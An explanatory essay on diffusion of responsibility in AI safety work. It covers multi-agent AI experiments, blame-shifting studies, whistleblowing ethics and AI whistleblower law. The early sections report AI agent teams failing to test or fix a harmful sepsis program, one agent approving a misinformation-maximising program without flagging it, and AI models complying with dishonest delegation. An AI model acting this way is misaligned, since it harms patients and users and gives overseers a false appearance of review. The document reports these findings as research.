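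### What the teams failed to check

Each coder could do its own part well without anyone finding out whether the finished program was safe. To see how often this happened, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the records of every run. It noted whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program was harming patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent said fixing the problem was another agent's job, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

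Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often than single agents did, even though the researchers counted a test if any of the nine agents ran one. In Darley and Latané's experiment, by contrast, five hesitant bystanders could together be as likely to report the seizure as one bystander alone. The Mythos Preview teams also discovered harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did discover it.

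An agent that stays within its assigned part may be working as intended. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can cause harm too. A conscientious employee may leave another team's product alone for the same reason.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the safety gap these behaviours account for. The method works in two steps:

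1. Estimate how much higher single agents score than teams, allowing for which model they use.
2. Add testing, discovery and attempted fixes to the calculation, and see how much of the difference remains. If teams score worse because they do these things less often, most of the gap should disappear when runs with the same behaviour are compared.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for testing reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviours account for about 84% of the gap.

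This supports diffusion of responsibility as the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned each run to a single agent or a team, so they can say that the arrangement caused the difference in safety. But they did not control whether agents tested the program, and something else, such as a clearer overall plan, might lead an agent both to test more and to write a better program. The model that read the records also had each run's result, which could have influenced which behaviours it reported, even though it had to quote evidence for each one.

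### Why a safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of making the teams as safe as single agents.

| Change to the team | What it involved | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could message one another | Helped partly with two models |
| Review | A reviewer had to approve each coder's part | No reliable improvement |
| Safety review | Reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole system | No reliable improvement |
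| Everyone responsible | Every coder was personally responsible for overall safety and had to fix any problem it saw | No reliable improvement |
| Manager responsible | Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which decided what to do | No reliable improvement |
| Safety document | The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
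| Safety lead | One coder was responsible for overall safety and could change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety lead and document | Both of the above | As safe as single agents with all five models |

Telling every coder that it was responsible did not work, even though every coder then had permission to fix any part of the program. The safety lead had the same permission, but the main difference was that the team had only one lead, so it could not leave the job to seven others with the same instruction. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lead's success to awareness of the safety goal combined with authority to pursue it. Every coder had both in the version that failed, which suggests that giving them to a single agent also matters.

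Making the manager responsible may have failed for a different reason. The manager depended on coders to report problems, and a coder that never ran the whole program had little to report. Similarly, a reviewer could approve eight parts that each looked correct without learning that the finished program discharged patients with sepsis.

The mediation analysis suggests that the lead and the document help in different ways.

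| Arrangement | Points gained over the ordinary team | Points left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixes | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

When there was a safety lead, somebody tested the program and fixed what was wrong. The document hardly changed how often that happened, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, for example by treating doubtful cases instead of discharging them.

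If people behave similarly, Carla should name Ben as the person responsible for wrong doses, let him change any of the three products, and write down what error rate the company will accept. If she simply told all three product teams that they were responsible, Norman and Reed's logic would let her hold every team to account afterwards, but the hazard would not get fixed. The experiment doesn't show whether Ben should work inside a product team or in a separate safety team, because the lead in the programming tasks was one of the coders and the researchers did not compare that lead with an outsider on the same task.

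### How far the results extend

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and designed both programming tasks so that safety conflicted with money or views. In many real jobs, a careful team could be safe and still meet its other goals. They also treated the single agent's choice as the standard to match. That is reasonable for the sepsis task, where a missed case was fatal, although a team that missed more cases stayed closer to its budget.

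The evidence about causes is also weaker for the news task. Testing, discovery and attempted fixes account for only 16% of the gap there, and the estimate is not statistically significant. On average, teams noticed harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they less often had a known harm to fix or ignore. Across the five models, the safety lead alone had no clear effect on the news task. The lead and document together raised the score by 8.5 points, about two thirds of the 12.4-point gap.

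The researchers also had agents write business proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with activities such as evading sanctions or predatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team made the team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the other models had a smaller initial gap between teams and single agents.

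These experiments followed up an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That study used the two programming tasks and ten proposals modelled on real cases of US agencies taking action against companies. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics.

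Single agents refused to write a proposal more often than teams did, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. An AI model gave the main scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' work less ethical.

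The records show how some of these concerns got lost. When agents objected to a proposal by email, others ignored them and then left them out of later emails. On the news task, one coder wrote a program that maximised misinformation and asked another coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced program, but approved the harmful one without mentioning the difference. Shen and colleagues warn that a reviewer can create the appearance of oversight and make the others less careful.

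With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the sepsis task and the proposals, but not on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps on the sepsis task with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This shows that a gap can return, but not that the newer models are worse, because the two studies organised their teams differently. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. One scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. The results are therefore strongest for Claude models, and provide little evidence of how people would behave in Carla's company.

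### Arranging decisions so that one person is responsible

A company could try to design its decisions so that only one person is responsible for each outcome. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that this has a drawback for decisions in which people act in turn and know what everyone before them did.

Under one definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. A decision procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. That a procedure allows diffusion in this sense does not show whether people using it actually hold back from acting.

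Suppose a new version of the model needs approval from Ben and then from a release manager. If both approve it and a user takes a wrong dose, both are responsible, because either could have blocked the release. The company could avoid this shared responsibility by making Ben's opinion advisory. The manager would then be the only person responsible, but also the only one who could stop a dangerous release.

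Naumov and Tao prove that if a procedure for two people rules out diffusion, one of them must be a "dictator", someone with the power from the start to bring about any outcome alone. With more than two people, a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship". The group may first settle who will decide, but at some point before the procedure ends, one person must have the power to choose any of the outcomes. For example, Carla could decide before each release whether Ben or the manager has the final say.

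Under their definition, Carla would not be responsible for a release that Ben approved, because once she had chosen him she could not guarantee that he would block it. This would be true even if she had picked him because he approved everything. Ludwig would blame her for that choice. The definition is useful for identifying who could have stopped something, but it leaves out the people who assigned that power.

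The theorem doesn't cover secret ballots, in which people choose at the same time. It also doesn't show that diffusion is always bad. Two people who can each block a release may be safer than one if both really check, though it will be harder to say afterwards who was responsible. Shen and colleagues' careless reviewers show that one or both may fail to check.

### Whom people punish for a delegated choice

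Economists study whom people blame for harm by letting participants in a game pay to take money away from each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

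| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

By delegating, A avoided most of the punishment for an unfair split. A also earned more by delegating, with an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

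Participants seem to have understood this. Only 17% of A players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, but 56% did when receivers could. In another version, groups played ten rounds with different partners. Delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a die. When the die chose the unfair split, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Leaving the choice to a die reduced the blame on A even though nobody else could be blamed, but passing the choice to a person reduced it more.

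Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that predicts the punishments better than rules based only on the outcome or on how unkind a player's action was. They ask how much each player's action raised the chance of an unfair split. Write p for the chance before anyone has acted, and q for the chance once A has delegated. If B then makes the unfair choice, the chance rises to 1. If q is larger than p, the shares of responsibility are

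A's share = (q − p) / (1 − p)

B's share = (1 − q) / (1 − p).

If delegating makes an unfair split less likely, B has all the responsibility.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dose hazard goes unfixed before Carla decides what to do about it. Ben is capable but new to the work, so giving him the hazard raises the chance to 20%. If Ben then ignores it, Carla's share of the responsibility is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%, and Ben's is 89%. If she gives him the hazard but no power to delay a release, the chance might rise to 90% immediately. Carla's share would then be 89% and Ben's 11%.

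The measure predicts that observers will be lenient with a delegate who had little power. Like Sun's, it divides a fixed total, so it doesn't measure how much blame each person deserves.

### When the delegate has no real choice

In two other experiments, observers were less discerning. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), player A received $10 to split with a poorer player, C. A could instead sell the right to split it to an intermediary, B, at a price A chose. B had $5 of her own but could not refuse. If A set the price at $10, B had to keep the whole $10 to cover it, so C got nothing. A fourth player, D, could then reduce A's earnings, but not B's.

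D took away $5.22 on average when A kept the $10 directly, and $4.30 when A made the same $10 by selling the game. Either way, C had nothing and B could not have changed the outcome. D also had no way to punish B, so the reduction can't be punishment moving from A to B. It seems to come from the distance between A and the result. Coffman found the effect even when the intermediaries were completely passive.

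How much punishment fell depended on how the game described A's action. In one variant, A allowed the intermediary to take the money from C, and punishment did not fall significantly. In another, with 24 participants, average punishment for making $10 fell from $7.67 to $6.38 when an intermediary passed the money on. Coffman suggests that people may be more forgiving when they see the transaction as a sale.

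The economist Oexl extended Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment by letting the delegate choose only between two unfair splits. Observers still punished the delegator less than someone who had made an unfair choice directly. They also punished the delegate more than when the delegator had chosen, although the delegate had no fair option. The delegate's extra punishment disappeared when the delegate could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits.

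This is bad news for Ben if he can file complaints but not delay a release. If he has to choose between two ways of shipping a model that gives wrong doses, people may remember his choice but forget that Carla gave him no safe option. A dated message from him telling Carla that neither option was safe would help him.

### Whether delegating makes people behave worse

If delegating protects people from blame, they may also use it to get things done that they would not do themselves. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main experiment, the option to delegate did not make outcomes worse. When receivers could punish, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if player A could delegate the decision to player B, and 38% if A could not. About 40% of the B players who received the decision chose the unfair split, but the rest protected the receivers by choosing the fair one.

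A delegator who can choose the delegate has more control. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires the agent feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

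Carla also chooses her delegates. She could assign the dose hazard to the product manager least likely to delay a release, without telling anyone to ignore it. The manager might assume she wants the release on time, and neither of them would have to decide that wrong doses are acceptable.

Delegating to AI can have a similar effect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about three quarters were honest. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in six were honest. A vague instruction let people benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

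In later experiments, the researchers had people write instructions for either a human or an AI model. People asked for cheating about equally often in both cases. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, AI models were much more likely than humans to comply, although explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance. Replacing a human delegate with an AI system can therefore remove a safeguard, because the human might have refused. If Ben tells an agent to "keep wrong-dose reports to a minimum", he may get fewer reports even though wrong doses are no less common.

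### Blame that people give and blame that people deserve

These experiments measure whom people blame, which can differ from whom they should blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, receivers took 1.31 points from A when B chose unfairly and 0.24 when B chose fairly, although A had done the same thing in both cases. If blame should depend on what a person did and could have foreseen, A's punishment should not have changed.

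Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) found in *Why Blame?* that people wrongly blamed agents for outcomes the agents could not control. An agent chose between a safe payment and a lottery on behalf of another person, who received the result and then divided some money between the agent and a third party. People gave the agent less if the agent had chosen the lottery and it lost, or had chosen the safe payment and the lottery would have won.

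The punishments also measure blame imperfectly. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that games about splitting money capture blameworthy behaviour only indirectly. Keeping most of $20 in a laboratory also differs greatly from leaving a dangerous product on sale. Participants in these games judge from a few facts in a few minutes, without the months a court or an accident inquiry has to establish who knew what.

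Still, the experiments suggest that observers of a real reassignment may be too lenient with Carla because Ben made the last decision, and too harsh on Ben because his name was next to the hazard. Ludwig's conditions for shelter from blame correct for both errors because they depend on whether Carla had good reason to rely on Ben. An investigator could write down what each person knew and could have done at the time, and only then consider how badly things turned out.

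Delegating doesn't reduce blame in every experiment. *Shifting Blame?* tested what happens when a decision maker has a spokesperson announce an unfair split of money. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily. Spokespeople tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the split was necessary, and receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. If Carla sends Ben to apologise to users for a hazard that she gave him no power to fix, both may be blamed more than if she had explained the decision herself.

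## What former owners still owe when they know of the hazard

Ana did not delegate the dose hazard to Ben, so Ludwig's conditions for people who delegate don't determine what she owes. If she still owes anything, it must be because of what she knows and what she can do with that knowledge.

### Why knowing can create a duty

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument for a duty of this kind. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes matters very little beside a death. Singer generalises that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offers a weaker principle, under which the duty holds only when we would give up nothing morally significant.

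Singer's weaker principle is enough to give Ana a reason to write to Ben if she suspects that nobody has told him about the wrong doses, since writing takes only ten minutes. Singer argues that the man at the pond has no less of a duty to help when other people are standing around doing nothing. But the case would be different if a lifeguard were already in the water, and Ana may reasonably think of Ben as the lifeguard. The argument therefore gives her a reason to act only to the extent that she has reason to doubt that he is dealing with the hazard.

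Singer's principle would apply equally to any colleague who had read the report, but Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) gives a reason that applies to Ana in particular. Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people whose interests are vulnerable to our actions and choices, and that this responsibility is stronger the more we can affect them. Users of the chat model now depend mainly on Ben. But if only Ana knows that an earlier update made the wrong doses more frequent, they depend on her for that information, regardless of who is assigned the hazard. They stop depending on her for it once Ben knows it too.

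A third argument is that Ana can leave the hazard to Ben only as long as she reasonably believes he is dealing with it. If she learns that he never heard of it, she loses that reason. Collins and Lawford-Smith allow for a new duty of this kind but don't say how demanding it is. Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) explains where it might come from. He thinks that many special duties divide up a general duty that everyone has, so that each person in need has somebody in particular looking after them. If the assigned protector fails, the general duty remains, and others have to step in. Goodin was writing about states and refugees, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who made the assignment, so it also applies to an employee whose duty somebody else took away.

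The law requires little of what former owners owe. English and American courts generally recognise no duty to rescue a stranger, though some places have created one by statute. Vermont can fine a person up to $100 for failing to give reasonable help to someone in grave physical danger, and France can imprison a person for up to five years. These laws deal with emergencies, and a 3% error rate in a test report probably wouldn't count as one.

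American courts have been more willing to impose a duty on people with special knowledge. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned her, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. Ana has no patient and cannot name a victim, so the ruling wouldn't apply to her. But she could easily make the same mistake as the psychologist, who gave his warning to people who seemed to be the right ones but didn't pass it on.

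### Objections to a continuing duty

Former owners who keep intervening can do harm. If Ana comments on every test Ben runs, his colleagues may go on treating her as the real owner, and he may leave things for her to catch. In the programming experiments, one safety lead did better than eight coders who were all responsible, which suggests that this is a serious problem. That is a reason for Ana not to make Ben's decisions, but she can still tell him something he doesn't know, provided she tells him before anyone else and leaves the decision with him.

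Her knowledge also goes out of date. If she confidently warned Ben about a fault he had fixed a month earlier, she would waste his time, and after two such warnings he might ignore the third. She can avoid most of this by sending the test with her results and giving their date and model version.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, mainly outside the company. Ana can normally tell Ben what she found, because he is entitled to see it. But if the company restricts information about a hazard to people who currently work on it, Ana might break a rule by opening her own old files. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for handling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they worked on safety and alignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, quotes the company's statement and a response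 from Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI that July. Achiam did not think that safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said that nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. That isn't public, so we don't know whether the three were trying to warn anyone, but the case shows that an employee can lose her job over how she handles information, even if her reasons are good.

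The hardest objection is that the duty might never end. Someone who tests AI models for ten years may find hundreds of hazards, and she can't follow them all for the rest of her career. If knowing about a hazard obliged someone to see it fixed, a company could never relieve anybody of safety work. A workable duty therefore needs a point at which a former owner may stop following up.

### A duty with an end

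The following steps would meet most of these objections. Ana should always take the first three, but she should take the last two only if Ben does not act on the hazard.

1. Ana hands over in writing. She describes the hazard, how she tested for it, what she promised to whom, and what she doesn't know.
2. She gets confirmation that Ben has understood, for example by asking him to explain the hazard back to her, as doctors do with I-PASS. A reply of "thanks, got it" confirms only that the message arrived.
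3. She checks once, after enough time for him to have done something. In the dose case, that might be two weeks later, when he should have run the test twice.
4. If he has done nothing and has no good reason, she escalates the concern to someone who has authority over him, and tells him that she is doing so.
5. She goes outside the company only under much stricter conditions.

If the check in step 3 shows that Ben is running the tests and pursuing a fix, Ana's duty is over. She would have a new duty only if she learned something new, such as from a message from the hospital pharmacist showing that the errors have become worse. She doesn't have to look for new information. If someone asks her a question, as the engineer does after six weeks, what she owes that person depends partly on her reply.

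Carla can make most of this unnecessary by including the first three steps in the reorganisation and giving Ana paid time to do them. If Carla dissolved the team overnight and locked its files, Ana could still write down what she remembers, but she wouldn't owe a full handover because the company would have made one impossible.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple formula shows why confirmation matters so much. Another warning to Ben is worthwhile when

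chance he does not know × chance the warning helps × harm > cost of the warning.

The second term is the chance that a warning would prevent the harm if he did not know about the hazard. The harm is what we should expect if the hazard stays as it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance over the next few months of an injury that would cost £200,000, so the expected harm is £20,000. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of preventing the injury and costs £100 in Ana's and Ben's time.

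| What Ana knows about Ben | Chance he does not know | Expected benefit of another warning |
|---|---|---|
| His name is in a spreadsheet | 30% | 0.3 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £3,000 |
| He has explained the hazard back to her | 2% | 0.02 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £200 |
| He has also sent her last week's test results | 0.2% | 0.002 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £20 |

On these figures, the message to Ben is worth thirty times its cost if Ana has seen only a spreadsheet. A confirmed handover reduces the benefit to twice the cost, which still justifies one check. After that check, another message would cost more than it is worth. A message breaks even when there is a 1% chance that Ben does not know, because 0.01 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £100, which is what the message costs.

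The numbers are invented, but American product liability law contains a similar test. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of that law, a seller who learns of a danger after a sale must warn customers if a reasonable seller would. This depends mainly on whether customers probably don't know about the danger, whether they could receive a warning and act on it, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

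Under the formula, Ana should almost never stop reminding Ben about a hazard that could be catastrophic. If the expected harm were £2 billion, the break-even chance would fall to one in ten million, and no conversation with Ben could make her that sure of him. But a hundredth reminder is much less likely to help than the first, and frequent alarms make people slower to respond to new ones. For a hazard of that size, it makes more sense to spend money on a better check than on more reminders. An independent team could confirm every month that the tests were done, which would be more reliable than depending on Ana's memory.

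The formula has a more basic limit. If Ben knows everything Ana knows and does nothing, the first term is zero, so warning him again is worth nothing even though the hazard remains. Ana has to find out why he hasn't acted. He may be overworked or lack the power to delay a release, in which case Carla may not know that the arrangement has failed. Ana could then apply the formula to Carla. If there is a 60% chance that Carla doesn't know and a 50% chance that she would act if she did, telling her is worth £6,000.

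Ben may also have considered the evidence and decided that 3% is acceptable, which is now his decision to make. Ana may be certain that he is wrong but have no new information to give him, and finding out what each of them knows won't settle their disagreement.

### Objecting and being overruled

Roger Boisjoly was in this position on the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. He had found evidence that the rubber rings sealing the joints between sections of each rocket worked poorly in the cold. In July 1985 he wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering that people could die if the company did not give the problem priority.

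On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and in that discussion Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. The shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C), and all seven people on board died.

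Boisjoly had put his concern in writing, repeated it and objected at the decisive meeting. His managers understood him, so warning *them* again would not have helped. It is hard to blame him for the launch. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the new recommendation and kept arguing with the NASA managers there. They told him they would pass on his concerns, but the warning about the seals never reached those officials.

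Objecting and being overruled is enough only if the people with the power to stop the danger have heard the objection. This is easier to see in hindsight than it was that evening in Utah, when Boisjoly's own management had just overruled him. He worked for a contractor and may not have known that NASA's launch officials hadn't heard his objection. Ana has more time. If Ben's manager has overruled her concern about the dose hazard, she should find out whether the person who approves releases knows that anyone disagrees. If that person knows and approves the release anyway, she has probably done all she owes inside the company.

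### Going outside the company

Two philosophers disagreed about when an employee must go further and blow the whistle, meaning reveal the danger to the public or the authorities. Richard De George set out his view in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that engineers must tell their managers about a danger, but that Ford's engineers did not have to go public when their managers decided to accept the risk.

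On De George's account, whistleblowing is *permissible* when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other routes inside the company, going as far as the board if necessary.

It becomes *obligatory* if two more conditions hold:

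4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

Michael Davis rejected this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). De George treats the whistleblower rather like Singer's man at the pond, who happens to be able to prevent a harm. Davis thought that real whistleblowers are usually already involved in the wrong, often have little hope of preventing harm, and pay heavily for speaking. He proposed that an employee must reveal what she knows when

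1. the information comes from her work for an organisation,
2. she is a voluntary member of it,
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing,
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks, and
5. she is justified in both of these beliefs, and they are true.

Davis used Boisjoly as a test case. People remember Boisjoly as a whistleblower because he gave the commission documents and testimony about the teleconference. By then the crew were dead, so De George's conditions, which concern preventing harm, don't explain why he should have spoken. Davis's theory can explain it, because Boisjoly would have helped mislead the investigation if he had kept quiet while his employer gave an incomplete account.

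The two accounts give Ana different answers. Suppose that Ben, his manager and Carla all know about the wrong doses, the model is still giving them, and serious injuries are likely. De George would then let her go to a regulator if the board had also failed to act. Whether she *must* go depends mostly on whether her evidence would convince an impartial observer. A current test result might be enough, but one from an old version of the model might not.

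Davis would ask whether her own work contributes to the wrong. If she now designs menus for another product, it probably doesn't, so his theory gives her no duty to speak, even if one call to a regulator would prevent many injuries. That seems too lenient. Now suppose the company tells hospitals that its safety team has tested the model on medicine doses, but leaves out the 3%. The company is then using her old report to deceive them. She should correct this even if nobody is likely to listen, although De George's last condition would excuse her.

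It seems reasonable to treat either account as enough to create a duty. Ana must go outside the company if she can prove a serious danger and has a good chance of stopping it, or if the company is using her work to mislead people about such a danger. In most other cases that meet De George's first three conditions, going outside is permissible. Among outside options, a confidential report to a regulator exposes fewer secrets than a social media post and is usually more useful, because a regulator can demand the current test results.

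### Whether the law protects someone who has been moved

California's SB 53 is the main American law written for whistleblowers in AI companies, and it protects some employees more than others. A "covered employee" may report a danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injury from loss of control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. The dose hazard falls outside the law, so suppose that Ana's team had instead found that the model could give expert help in making a biological weapon, and that Carla then moved Ana to the menus.

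The definition does not specify when the employee must have been responsible. If she must be responsible when she speaks, Ana lost her protection the day Carla reassigned her. If she must have been responsible when she learned of the danger, Ana is still protected. The present tense and the ban on retaliating against "a covered employee for disclosing" fit the first reading better. The second reading fits the law's purpose, since otherwise a company could remove an employee's protection by giving her a new job just before she spoke.

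LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear even for people who have stayed in one job, though it doesn't discuss reassignment. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide, and thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. This would help Ana if she had moved to another safety team, but not if she now designs menus.

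Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law would have avoided the question. They covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer, according to San Francisco Public Press's *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the later changes.

Ana would have a much stronger case if Carla had moved her *because* she raised the danger. She was covered when she raised it, and a punitive transfer can be retaliation. Under the text on Counsel Stack (2025), she would only have to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway.

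Whether SB 53 protects a report also depends on who receives it. The law covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Ben qualifies only if he has that power, so a report to him alone may not be protected if he lacks it.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update on what the company has done, and directors and officers normally see the reports every quarter. The channel would spare Ana much of the checking and escalation, but the company may not have to let her use it once she has moved. Anonymity also wouldn't help her much if everyone knows that only she had studied the hazard.

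If Ana isn't a covered employee, she can rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a *violation of the law*, including a violation of SB 53. She could not safely report that the model helps people make weapons, but she could report that the company has stopped running the weapons tests it promised in its published safety framework. She may therefore be best protected if she reports the hazard as a failure to follow that framework.

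Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that developers don't have to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk, or act on it, until harm has occurred. Until then, the state relies on employees to come forward, and it would be odd to exclude the person who found the danger because their duties were reassigned.

Other laws treat people who have moved or left more generously.

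| Law | What someone can report | Covers Ana after she moves? | Covers her after she leaves the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for covered employees | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear, and doubtful |
| California's general law | Violations of the law | Yes | Unclear |
| New York's labour law | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Yes | Yes |
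| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI security vulnerabilities, AI-related violations of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Yes | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Yes | Yes |

New York's is the only one of these American laws in force that would clearly cover a warning about the dose hazard itself. LawAI notes that it can apply to a significant danger to even one person. The federal bill would fill most of the gap elsewhere. It uses a "substantial and specific" danger test, which has protected federal government employees for decades. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts applying this test have not required a catastrophe. The bill dates from May 2025, and two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment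 to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The original bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which adds that it would cover former employees and contractors.

The EU directive, adopted in 2019, expressly protects people whose employment has ended, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employee may go straight to an authority. She may normally go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. De George recommends a similar order of steps. SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency. Because the directive covers breaches of EU rules rather than dangers in general, Ana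 would need reason to think that the wrong doses broke such a rule, perhaps one on product safety.

### Whether resigning ends the duty

Several researchers left AI companies over safety in the autumn of 2026, and their cases raise the question of whether an employee can fulfil a duty by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a statement reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

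Coxon was not a former owner of a known hazard. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. If he thought his work was speeding up a dangerous race, resigning ended his contribution to it, which matters a great deal on Davis's account.

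David Robinson's position at OpenAI was closer to Ana's. He had helped draft the company's framework for managing serious risks and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He resigned in the autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company was not careful enough. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson had felt he ought to stay and fight for change but thought this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

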